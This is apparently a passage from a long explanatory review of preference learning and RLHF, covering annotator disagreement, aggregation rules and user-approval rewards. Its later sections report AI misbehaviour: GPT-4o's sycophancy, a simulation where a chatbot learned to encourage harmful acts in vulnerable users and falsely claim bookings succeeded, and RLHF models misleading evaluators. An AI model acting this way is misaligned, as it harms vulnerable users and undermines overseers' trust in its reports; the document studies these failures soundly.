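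The researchers also found that choosing answers by the low end of each answer's range of possible scores, instead of by a single score, made the models less likely to favour harmful answers, and they judged helpfulness almost as well.

This kind of caution would not help the low-income students. The utilities of mentioning the grant are widely spread, and the low end is the 1 unit that high-income users lose, so a cautious system would leave the grant out. The means in the bell-curve version would not help either, because when the model fits the choices between two answers, the answer most people prefer must have the higher mean. DPL could warn developers that users disagree about the grant, but someone would still have to find out why.

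### Tests on newer models and data

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested DPL on disagreements among real annotators. It used MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people rated each answer. Annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers read samples of these cases to find the causes. Length was a factor in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth in each dataset. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request. This is good evidence that hidden context is common and that much disagreement is not random error. It is much weaker evidence of harm to an unseen group, because people whose preference about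 length is outvoted are usually harmed little.

They then trained several reward models based on Llama 3 and tested each on 500 new pairs from each dataset. Accuracy in the table is how often the model's choice matched an annotator's. The AUC (0.5 is guessing) measures how well the model distinguished pairs with strong disagreement from pairs without it.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUC |
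|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| DPL, original bell-curve version | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Revised bell-curve version | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Classifier that predicts the spread of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The Bradley–Terry model could not detect disagreement, although its training data included every annotator's choice. Training a chatbot on its scores would push the chatbot as firmly towards one side of a divisive question as towards an answer that everyone liked. The original DPL method detected some disagreement but predicted choices in MultiPref barely better than chance. The revised version avoided this loss of accuracy by also learning from ties and from whether a preference was slight or strong. The classifier, which learned from ratings of individual answers, was the best at detecting disagreement. Much of the improvement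 therefore came from information that a choice between two answers does not contain.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, using four datasets and newer versions of Llama 3. On a standard benchmark, a bell-curve model trained on MultiPref chose the better answer 73.2% of the time, compared with 71.7% for Bradley–Terry. With training on HelpSteer3 instead, the bell-curve model scored 78.7% and Bradley–Terry 79.4%. The bell-curve model's means and spreads were also strongly correlated, so the spread did not measure disagreement alone.

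Part of the reason is that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute size of a spread. The r² statistic avoids this problem because it is a ratio. Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a small chatbot and scored its answers with a stronger one. When the bell-curve model provided the reward, the quality of the answers soon fell as the chatbot learned to exploit that model's flaws. Adding two rough quality labels for each answer prevented this and improved accuracy.

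*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) drops the bell curve and adapts diffusion, a technique best known for generating images, to draw many possible scores for each answer. Their distribution can take any shape, including one with separate peaks for people who like an answer and people who dislike it. Such splits are common in HelpSteer2, where 24% of the answers received both low and high ratings for helpfulness.

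The model's scores formed separate regions for 38% of the answers on which annotators' helpfulness ratings were at most one point apart, 56% of those on which the ratings differed by two points or more, and 63% of those with both low and high ratings. The trend is encouraging, but the 38% figure means the model would often indicate a split where people nearly agree. On the distance measure where it did best, its predicted spread of helpfulness ratings was 22% closer to the real one than the prediction of a baseline that used the same spread for every answer. For correctness ratings, the baseline was slightly better on two of the three distance measures.

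Penalising answers with a wide spread improved this model's choices among candidates, but by less than 0.4 percentage points in every test. The version that Wang and colleagues compared with human ratings had also learned from explicit scores for qualities such as helpfulness, so its success does not show that anonymous comparisons would have been enough.

Even a reward model that fits anonymous comparisons perfectly does not show why people disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that an even split between two answers could come from different populations. Everyone might be choosing at random, half the people might firmly prefer each answer, or everyone might consider the answers equally good and pick one only because they have to. Developers might reasonably average out the random choices, give the two camps different answers, and ask the indifferent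 annotators a better question, but they cannot tell from anonymous choices which population they have.

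## What anonymous comparisons cannot show, and what further information adds

In the college-aid example, users always chose the answer that was better for them, so their choices revealed nothing about how much they cared. Real annotators sometimes waver. If they waver mostly when little is at stake, the share of people who choose an answer gives some information about how strong their preferences are. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that standard training can still favour the wrong answer.

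Their example has two groups, who compare an option with a default that is worth 0 to everyone. Suppose that 70% of people gain 1 unit from the option and 30% lose 10, so its average utility is −2.3. Each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities. People in the majority pick the option 73.1% of the time, and people in the minority almost never do. Overall, the option wins

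0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 0.005% = 51.2%

of comparisons. The reward model therefore scores it slightly above the default, by about 0.05, and the chatbot learns to favour something that makes people worse off on average. The result would be the same if the minority lost 1,000 units, because they already reject the option almost every time.

### Why decided people count for less

Aouad and colleagues also derive how much each person influences the reward model. They suppose that a person's utility for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as length and politeness, and that the differences between the features of two answers follow a bell curve. Standard training then learns feature weights proportional to

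average over people of (w × the person's own feature weights)

Here w is the average of p(1 − p) over all pairs of answers, where p is the person's chance of choosing the first answer. Recovering average utility would require w to be the same for everyone. But p(1 − p) is 0.25 when a person is equally likely to choose either answer and only 0.0099 when they choose one of them 99% of the time. People with firm preferences therefore have a smaller w.

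People still influence training as their preferences become extremely strong, contrary to Aouad and colleagues' conclusion that training ignores them. A stronger preference reduces w but increases the feature weights that w multiplies, and under the bell-curve assumption the product levels off above zero. Compared with someone whose utility gaps between answers have a standard deviation of 1, a person with the same tastes but preferences ten or a hundred times as strong has about 1.9 times as much influence. The minority in the opening example also has influence, lowering the option's share from 73% to 51%, but each member counts as roughly one firm vote, however much they stand to lose.

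### Different populations with the same data

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can correctly rank answers by average utility in every population, even with unlimited anonymous comparisons. In the grant example, the comparisons are the same whether or not low-income applicants gain enough to make mentioning the grant better on average. A deterministic algorithm therefore gives the same ranking in both cases and must be wrong in one.

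That argument assumes that each person always makes the same choice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to choice probabilities that vary smoothly with the gap in utility, as in the Bradley–Terry model. It gives several proofs, one of which uses a version of Arrow's theorem, a classic result on the limits of voting rules. A simpler illustration compares the population in the opening example with a second one, in which everyone gains 0.047 units from the option. The option also wins 51.2% of comparisons there, but its average utility is positive. If each person makes one anonymous comparison, the data cannot distinguish the two populations, even with infinitely many people.

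Developers cannot always correct the scores by estimating how much people differ. The two populations produce the same data, although the variance of people's utilities for the option is 25.4 in the first and zero in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method that minimises an average loss over anonymous comparisons can reliably estimate this variance, and most practical training methods are of this kind.

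These results rule out a guarantee that covers every population. A method can still succeed in a particular population, and developers can improve its chances by collecting more information or making an assumption about how people differ.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility can be lost because of the missing information. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is highest. A distortion of 4 means that average utility could be as low as a quarter of what was possible.

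Utilities in the model run from 0 to 1, and a person chooses answer x over answer y with probability σ(k × (u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve. The number k measures how consistently people choose the answer they like better. With k = 5, a person choosing between an answer with utility 1 and an answer with utility 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose that k = 5 and that 4.8% of people get a utility of 1 from answer a and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets 0.02 from each of the other answers and nothing from a. The minority's strong preference for a balances the majority's weak preference against it, so every answer wins half of its comparisons against every other. Answer a has an average utility of 0.048, compared with 0.019 for each of the others, but the data cannot distinguish it from them. If there are many answers,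 a method that has one comparison from each person will almost certainly fail to pick a, and users will get on average about 40% of the utility they could have had.

Nash learning from human feedback keeps the loss as low as this limit allows. Instead of giving each answer a score, it looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other permitted policy. The guarantee follows from a bound on how often one answer can beat another. If U is average utility, then

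P(x beats y) − ½ ≤ (k/4) × U(x) − (σ(k) − ½) × U(y)

The same bound holds for policies. Let x be the Nash policy and y the policy with the highest average utility. The left side cannot be negative, so

U(best) / U(Nash) ≤ (k/4) / (σ(k) − ½)

This is 2.5 when k = 5, which matches the unavoidable loss. RLHF compares each answer with a mixture of rivals rather than directly with the best answer, so the proof must use bounds of this kind twice, and the guarantee involves the square of the ratio. The table shows the share of the best possible average utility that each method guarantees.

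| k | Nash learning | RLHF with no limit on how far the chatbot changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 5 | 39% | 16% |
| 10 | 20% | 4% |

The same results apply to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common shortcut that trains the chatbot on comparisons without building a separate reward model.

These guarantees are for the worst-case population and do not predict what users will experience. They also concern only the average, so a method can have low distortion and still serve a minority badly. When there are only two possible answers, Nash learning follows the majority and leaves out the Pell Grant, just as RLHF does.

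In practice, developers penalise a chatbot for moving too far from the original model. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's guarantee no longer holds under this penalty and that its distortion can grow exponentially with k, while the guarantee for Nash learning stays the same. The following numbers fit their three-answer construction with k = 10.

| | Answer a | Answer b | Answer c |
|---|---|---|---|
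| Utility for one user in 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for everyone else | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of comparisons won against c | 0.022% | 0.025% | – |

If almost all the training comparisons involve c, the reward model scores b above a, because b wins slightly more often against c. This would do no harm if the chatbot could give c, which has the highest score. But if the original model almost never gave c, the penalty keeps it rare, and the chatbot learns to give b, which benefits a tiny minority and leaves everyone else worse off. The average utility of b is 0.0002, about 500 times lower than that of a.

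The example is extreme, since c has to appear in the data about 21,000 times as often as a or b. Milder changes in which answers people compare can also affect the ranking. Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys, using an assumed formula to estimate how much different groups valued each response. For 306 questions, changing how often each response appeared as the alternative in a comparison could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the winner. In half of the affected questions, changing the alternative in 23% of the comparisons was enough.

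The problem may also affect users choosing between chatbots. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, fits the same formula to visitors' choices. The top-ranked model may therefore be less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, which could worsen the problem.

### Linking answers to people

One inexpensive addition is to record which comparisons came from the same annotator, without recording anything else about that person. If people in the two populations above answered the same question twice, 37% of the first population would choose the option both times, compared with 26% of the second. The first figure is higher because people in that population have settled, opposing views.

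Shirali and colleagues use this difference to estimate the variance that anonymous data cannot provide. Let J₁ be the chance that a person chooses the same given answer twice, and J₂ the chance that they choose it the first time and the other answer the second time. Then

variance of the utility gap ≈ (J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²) / (slope of σ at the average gap)²

Annotators do not have to answer the same question twice. A model can learn how an annotator's choice on one question predicts their choice on another, and then estimate J₁ and J₂. In a small simulation with three groups, ordinary DPO favoured compromise answers over the groups' favourites, even though the compromises had lower average utility. Correcting DPO with the estimated variance reversed this preference.

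The correction is only approximate, and two answers per person are not always enough. In a third population, 33% of people gain 4.5 units from the option and 67% lose 0.96. The option again wins 51% of comparisons, and 37% of people again choose it twice, but its average utility is +0.84 instead of −2.3. The repeated answers show that people have a lasting disagreement, but not which side has more at stake.

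Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous choices cannot reveal why people disagree, and they also work out which extra answers can. Letting annotators abstain measures how many have no preference. Asking them the same question again measures lasting disagreement. It equals twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person contradicts themselves. If two people disagree half the time and one person changes their answer 10% of the time, lasting disagreement is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

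Developers need both kinds of information to choose the right response to a disagreement. In simulated cases that called for different responses but produced the same ordinary comparisons, a rule that used only those comparisons did little better than chance, while a rule that also used repeats and abstentions reliably chose the right response. The method assumes that a person's second answer is a fresh judgement. Annotators who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would make their disagreements look more settled than they are.

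Repeating a comparison, even without limit, measures the strength of a preference only if people with more at stake choose more consistently. A rich applicant who finds the grant slightly annoying and a poor applicant who cannot afford college without it might each give the same answer every time. Someone may also be certain about a spelling mistake but waver over a medical decision. Developers would have to ask people how much an answer matters to them, or measure what happens to them afterwards.

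If developers know which groups exist, they can assemble panels with a representative of each. Shirali and colleagues prove that the panels' unanimous decisions then give the right ranking, provided that the groups are equally large and their members follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The chance that everyone chooses a, divided by the chance that everyone chooses b, is

exp(sum over the panel of r(a) − r(b))

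so the odds depend on the total utility gap, which is what averaging requires. A panel of ten people drawn in proportion from the opening example has seven who gain 1 and three who lose 10. The total is −23, so a unanimous panel will almost certainly reject the option, which is the right decision.

Only about one such panel in 10,000 would be unanimous. With more than three groups, any method that trains the chatbot directly on the panels' choices and reliably finds the best policy must provably discard every split decision. The approach was tested by fine-tuning Llama 3 for three simulated groups, who liked long, short and medium-length text. The reward model matched the groups' average preference 93.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% after ordinary training. But the simulation could keep drawing new choices until all three groups agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

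### Choosing among three answers

An and Du liken the format of a comparison to the design of a ballot. Asking people to choose among three answers instead of two can reveal differences that pairs hide. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this with two groups of equal size and exactly opposite tastes. If members of one group choose an answer with probability p, members of the other choose it with probability 1 − p, so the combined choices split evenly on every pair, just as they would in a population with no preferences.

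Suppose the answers are short, medium and long, and each step in length is worth 2 units to one group and −2 to the other. If people choose their favourite of the three, the short and long answers each get 44% of the choices and the medium one gets 12%. In a population without preferences, each would get a third, so the medium answer's low share shows that there are two groups.

Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier theorem from econometrics to show that if infinitely many people each choose once among three answers, their choices are enough to recover the full distribution of preferences, even if nobody records who made which choice. The theorem assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features, that the answers vary enough in those features, and that a formula gives how often people with a given preference make each choice. In the grant example, where each person always makes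 the same choice from the same answers, adding a third answer would not generally show how much the low-income applicants gain.

The assumption about known features also matters. If the features include length and tone but not whether an answer mentions financial aid, developers may learn which writing styles people prefer without learning whether they value information about the Pell Grant.

### Assuming that people differ symmetrically

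The sign estimator keeps ordinary anonymous comparisons and adds an assumption instead of more data. Standard training fits the share of people who choose each answer, whereas the sign estimator tries only to put the more popular answer of each pair first. It chooses scores to maximise

average of (+1 if the scores agree with the person's choice, −1 if they do not)

This gives the same ranking as average utility if preferences are symmetric around their average, so that for every person who likes an answer more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. If two answers have the same average utility, this symmetry means each wins half the time. Raising one answer's average utility increases its share of the choices, so the answer that wins more than half the time must have the higher average.

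Both the opening example and the grant example break this assumption. In the opening example, the deviations from the average are +3.3 for 70% of people and −7.7 for the rest. The harmful option wins 51.2% of comparisons, so the sign estimator would still choose it. Following the majority can give the wrong answer when a minority has much more at stake.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on a less extreme population. They used GPT-4o-mini to simulate 200 people from their answers to long surveys, and asked each simulated person to compare 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. Standard training disagreed with the population's average preference on 11.6% of pairs, and the sign estimator on 8.2%. When the researchers made the variance of people's utilities twelve times as large, these rates rose to 18.2% and 11.2%.

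The simulated preferences did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method can tolerate some violations. But two simulated people's chances of choosing a given answer typically differed by only about 10 percentage points, and a sample of 200 may not include a small group with an unusual and serious need. A later version of *The Sign Estimator* reports that, on real human-feedback datasets, the method also predicted preferences more accurately than standard training. This is evidence about prediction, but most such datasets do not record how much each annotator had at stake.

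The method also needs more data, because its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons. Halving the error takes about eight times as many comparisons, while standard statistical methods usually need four times as many.

### Several reward models instead of one

If developers know which comparisons came from the same annotator, they can try to infer which group each annotator belongs to. Chidambaram and colleagues start with several copies of a chatbot, one for each group. They use how well each copy explains an annotator's choices to estimate the probability that the annotator belongs to each group. They then retrain each copy, giving more weight to annotators who are more likely to belong to its group, and repeat both steps.

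When Aouad and colleagues tried a similar method on their simulated population, dividing the annotators into two groups improved on standard training, but performance worsened with three or five. They suggest that the division left too little data for each group, or that the algorithm settled on a poor solution. The shortage of data would be most severe for a small minority. Shirali and colleagues suggest that developers who can learn a reliable reward model for each group average the scores, relabel the comparisons and train a single chatbot on the result. This avoids discarding disagreements, but it requires training and storing more models.

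In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models so that the share of models preferring an answer matches the share of annotators who prefer it. If 20% of annotators want to hear about the Pell Grant, reward models with 20% of the total weight should favour mentioning it. They don't assign annotators to groups, arguing that preferences change with context and that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

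The number of models needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of annotators. Finding a set of models that perfectly matches the annotators' choices is computationally intractable in general, but the paper's approximate method matched them better than any single reward model could. But many different sets of models can fit the same data, so any one model may not represent a real person or group. For example, a model might combine the low-income applicants' view of the grant with someone else's taste in jokes.

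The benefit to the unseen group depends on how developers use the models. If the chatbot picks one model at random for each conversation, only a fifth of the low-income applicants hear about the grant, whereas all of them can if it shows several answers side by side. The paper also proves that developers can remove the models that disagree most with the population without losing much overall accuracy. This could exclude dangerous views, but a model can disagree with the population without being harmful. The model for a group that differs only about financial aid would probably be kept, but the model for a group that differs on most topics might be removed.

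### A different answer for each user

Personalisation removes the need for a compromise when the system can find out who is asking. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* describes several methods. A developer can store a compact summary of each user's tastes, adjust a small part of the model for that user, or put past conversations and stated preferences in the prompt. The chatbot can also ask a question, such as "Will you need help paying for college?", which would reveal the hidden variable in the grant example.

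The paper argues that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off, and cites gains of 15% to 30% on a benchmark of personalised tasks. That is plausible for the Pell Grant example, where applicants' choices reflect real differences in what they need. Personalisation would not help where the feedback itself is wrong, as with the offensiveness labels for African American English. A new user also has no history to personalise from, and an applicant who has never heard of the grant cannot state a preference for information about it.

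Personalisation also risks loss of privacy, manipulation and users hearing only what they already believe. The paper therefore proposes limits on it, with safety rules that apply to everyone. Shirali and colleagues likewise argue that a single policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

### Average utility or the worst-off group

Even when each group's preferences are known, a single policy that serves everyone needs a rule for combining them. Chidambaram and colleagues describe a method proposed by Chakraborty and colleagues in 2024, which learns several reward models and maximises the lowest reward that any group receives. This "max-min" rule resembles worst-group training in classification. It is appealing because a large group cannot simply outweigh a small one. If low-income applicants made up 4% of the college chatbot's users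 instead of 20%, mentioning the grant would lower average utility, even though each of them would still gain 20 units.

Shirali and colleagues object that max-min requires information that comparisons do not contain. Adding 30 to all of one group's utilities leaves its members' choices unchanged, because those choices depend only on the differences between answers. It also leaves the ranking by average utility unchanged, since every answer's average rises by the same amount. But it can change which group is worst off, and so which answer max-min selects. They prove that, under fairly weak conditions, only weighted averages of the groups' utilities avoid this problem, which also rules out Nash welfare.

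The grant example shows how much the starting point matters. The table includes the one-line mention from the previous section.

| | Leave the grant out | Mention it in one line | Explain it in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for high-income users (80%) | 0 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Utility for low-income users (20%) | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| Average utility | 0 | 3.52 | 3.2 |
| Lower of the two groups' utilities | 0 | −0.1 | −1 |
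| The same, if low-income users start 30 units worse off | −30 | −12 | −10 |
| Larger of the two groups' regrets | 20 | 2 | 1 |

Max-min applied to the utilities alone favors leaving the grant out, because this spares rich applicants a small annoyance. If the calculation also accounts for how much worse off low-income applicants are to begin with, max-min favors the full explanation. Defenders of max-min usually mean the second calculation, but it requires facts about people's lives that no number of comparisons can supply.

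Chidambaram and colleagues propose protecting groups differently, by minimising the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is how much less it gets than it would under its own best policy. Adding a constant to all of a group's utilities does not change its regret, so Shirali and colleagues' objection does not apply to this rule. In the table, the rule selects the full explanation whatever the groups' starting points.

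But the rule does not account for how many people are in each group, so a few people with extreme preferences can determine the result. Suppose the insulting answer from the previous section benefits only one user in 1,000, who gains 200 units, and everyone else loses 1. The insult now lowers average utility, but minimising the largest regret selects it, because the one user would miss out on 200 units if the system refused, and nobody else loses more than 1 if it complies.

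Aouad and colleagues defend average utility with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under the theorem, society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both make consistent choices under risk, society treats people alike, and society is indifferent whenever everyone in it is. The theorem does not settle the dispute about chatbots, because its utilities describe how people choose between gambles, while a reward model's scores come from choices between definite answers. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge this difference. People who think that the worst-off have a stronger claim to help can also reject the theorem's assumptions about society.

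Weighted averages are compatible with that view, because developers can give some groups more weight. Shirali and colleagues consider equal weights the natural choice and say that departures need a strong justification, but they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people extra weight to reduce inequality. They see this as a social and political decision. Developers would also need to know which annotators are disadvantaged, and they could not learn that from repeated answers or a third option.

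## User approval as a reward when some users are vulnerable

Low-income applicants in the college-aid example would have approved of the answer that helped them, but some people approve of answers that harm them. A man who wrongly believes that his neighbours are spying on him may give a thumbs-up when a chatbot agrees with him. That rating records that he liked the answer but not that he is ill. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on such ratings, and withdrew it within days.

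### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the episode. On Friday 25 April, the company finished releasing an update that made its GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognised the problem from early usage and user feedback. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

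OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model remembers past conversations, and included fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that the combination may have contributed to the sycophancy. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and the user ratings probably amplified the shift.

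Harmless-looking changes can add up in this way. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and two separate changes each add 0.6 points to the flattering answer. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher. With both, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points. (The numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account gives no weights.)

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. OpenAI gave the users' reaction more weight than the testers' doubts and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

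In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation republished by Khaleej Times, employees said that users preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily, while the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate people and keep them talking. The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, reports that return rates had become key measures of success. If so, two of the company's measures shared a weakness, because a person who is becoming dependent on a chatbot also returns every day.

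OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to add a trial phase for volunteers. It did not promise in either statement to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward.

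OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could endanger people's mental health, but it did not publish a measurement of harm to any particular group or report that the model treated vulnerable people differently. The incident is good evidence that a reward based partly on approval can contribute to sycophancy, and that user tests can miss it. Evidence that training can single out a vulnerable minority comes from a simulation.

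### When approval and benefit diverge

For most requests, approval is a reasonable proxy for benefit. If a recipe fails or a program crashes, the user soon finds out and has a reason to press thumbs-down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why approval and benefit can differ. People like to have their views confirmed, they often rate an answer before its long-term effects appear, and they cannot see everything the chatbot has done.

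These weaknesses affect everyone, but they are most dangerous when a person's condition changes both what they want to hear and what would help them. To someone with a persecutory delusion, "nobody is following you" can seem like a failure to listen. A gambler who wants permission for one more bet may dislike a reminder of his debts. Someone who relies on the chatbot for company may prefer an invitation to keep talking over a suggestion to call a friend. In each case, the user's condition is the hidden variable (or "hidden context" in preference learning), and people with that condition tend to approve of the less helpful response.

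This makes the problem more like the health-cost score than the Pell Grant, because separating the groups' ratings would not solve it. A reward model trained only on the ratings of people with delusions would learn to reward answers that validate delusions. Worst-group training would not help either if it measured each group's welfare by its approval, because it would treat these users' dislike of a careful answer as something to fix.

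### A simulation with a vulnerable minority

Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. In the setting most relevant here, the chatbot acted as a therapist. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 76,800 opening messages from simulated users with problems such as gambling, drug use, theft or violent anger. It also wrote notes on each user's history and character, which the chatbot received as memories of earlier sessions.

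A second copy of Llama played the users and rated the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They then retrained the chatbot with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from good and bad examples and does not need two answers to the same prompt. The retrained chatbot held new conversations, and the researchers repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

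Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if harmful means can lead them to give positive feedback. In the therapy setting, the notes described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the other users as independent. Only the gameable users' simulated ratings rewarded the chatbot for encouraging whatever they were tempted to do. When every user was gameable, the chatbot began giving harmful answers within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, it praised a pharmacist's plan to pay for gambling by selling medicine from her workplace, and explained how to avoid getting caught.

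Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while behaving appropriately with the rest. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell.

Standard benchmarks did not reveal the change. They never presented the chatbot with the kind of person it had learned to treat badly. The researchers used a test of toxic language and two tests of sycophancy, which check whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question or its verdict on a piece of writing to suit the user's stated opinion. Even chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. With 2% gameable users, the differences disappeared.

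Two precautions gave mixed results. Adding conventional safety examples did little to reduce harmful answers in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up three quarters of the training data. It improved the benchmark scores, however, so developers could have mistaken the chatbot for a safer one. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases that passed the filter. In a separate ticket-booking setting where the booking tool kept failing, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

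The main limitation is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues decided that 2% of them would reward harmful encouragement, so the experiment shows what training can do when such people exist, but not how many there are or how they would rate a real chatbot. The therapy conversations lasted only one turn, and simulated approval was the whole reward in the main experiments, whereas OpenAI combined user ratings with other signals. The researchers acknowledge that some of their settings were unrealistic and explain that an equivalent experiment with real people would be expensive and ethically difficult.

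"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" also reports harmful behaviour in another family of models, Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters. It cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF taught language models to mislead human evaluators about whether their answers were correct. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the paper's finding that a model can learn to target vulnerable users even when they make up only 2% of all users. The finding remains an early demonstration of a mechanism, although later studies support parts of it.

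### How a policy can use what the reward leaves out

The thumbs-up does not record whether a user is vulnerable, but the conversation may reveal it. In an invented example, vulnerable people make up 2% of users, and the chatbot can either answer carefully or validate whatever the user wants to do.

| Policy | Approval from vulnerable users | Approval from other users | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
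| Careful with everyone | 30% | 70% | 69.2% |
| Validates everyone | 90% | 30% | 31.2% |
| Validates only vulnerable users | 90% | 70% | 70.4% |

If the policy cannot tell the two groups of users apart, careful answers earn far more approval, so the majority's good judgement protects the minority. But a policy that can tell them apart earns the most reward by treating them differently, and an A/B test would record this harmful policy as an improvement of 1.2 percentage points.

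This resembles the move from version (b) to version (a) in the first section's numerical example. A chatbot also has much richer information than the health-cost software did. People tell it about their illnesses, debts and loneliness, and it can ask for more.

The policy does not need to be certain. Let q be the probability, given the conversation, that the user is vulnerable. With the approval rates in the table, validation gains 60 points of approval if the user is vulnerable and loses 40 if not. It therefore earns more on average when

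60q > 40(1 − q)

which means when q is above 40%. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a cue must be about 33 times as common among them as among other users to raise q that far. If only 0.07% are vulnerable, it must be about 950 times as common. Mentioning stress would not be enough in either case, but a detailed account of aircraft stealing one's thoughts might be.

Williams and colleagues tested several weaker cues. When they removed the notes and made the difference between users hard to spot in the opening message, the chatbot had trouble telling them apart in one-turn conversations but did so easily in two-turn ones. When the opening messages were identical, it had to rely on the rest of the conversation, and it gave harmful responses in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. In another test, the gameable users differed only in liking red instead of blue.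 The chatbot learned to use this preference faster than it had learned to use descriptions of gullibility.

The colour test shows that the cue can be unrelated to vulnerability. But half of the users in these follow-up tests were gameable, which makes weak cues much more useful than they would be if only 2% were. The result with 2% gameable users relied on notes that described the users' characters. The experiments therefore don't show how well a chatbot could find a very small group from subtle signs.

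The policy has less opportunity for this kind of targeting when paid annotators provide the ratings. They usually judge conversations between a chatbot and someone else, so the text reveals nothing about the annotator. As Williams and colleagues explain, the policy can then learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. An annotator who reads the pharmacist's message is also unlikely to share her wish to gamble, and can see that encouraging theft is a bad answer. This protection is weaker when annotators chat with the model themselves, because their messages may reveal who they are. Paid annotators can also still reward flattery or confident mistakes.

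### Ratings of real conversations

The best evidence from real users comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Anthropic's Claude model classify 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer website, without people reading them. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own moral judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations showed severe potential for distorted beliefs. About one in 300 showed evidence of severe vulnerability, and the risk of these harms was generally higher when users were vulnerable.

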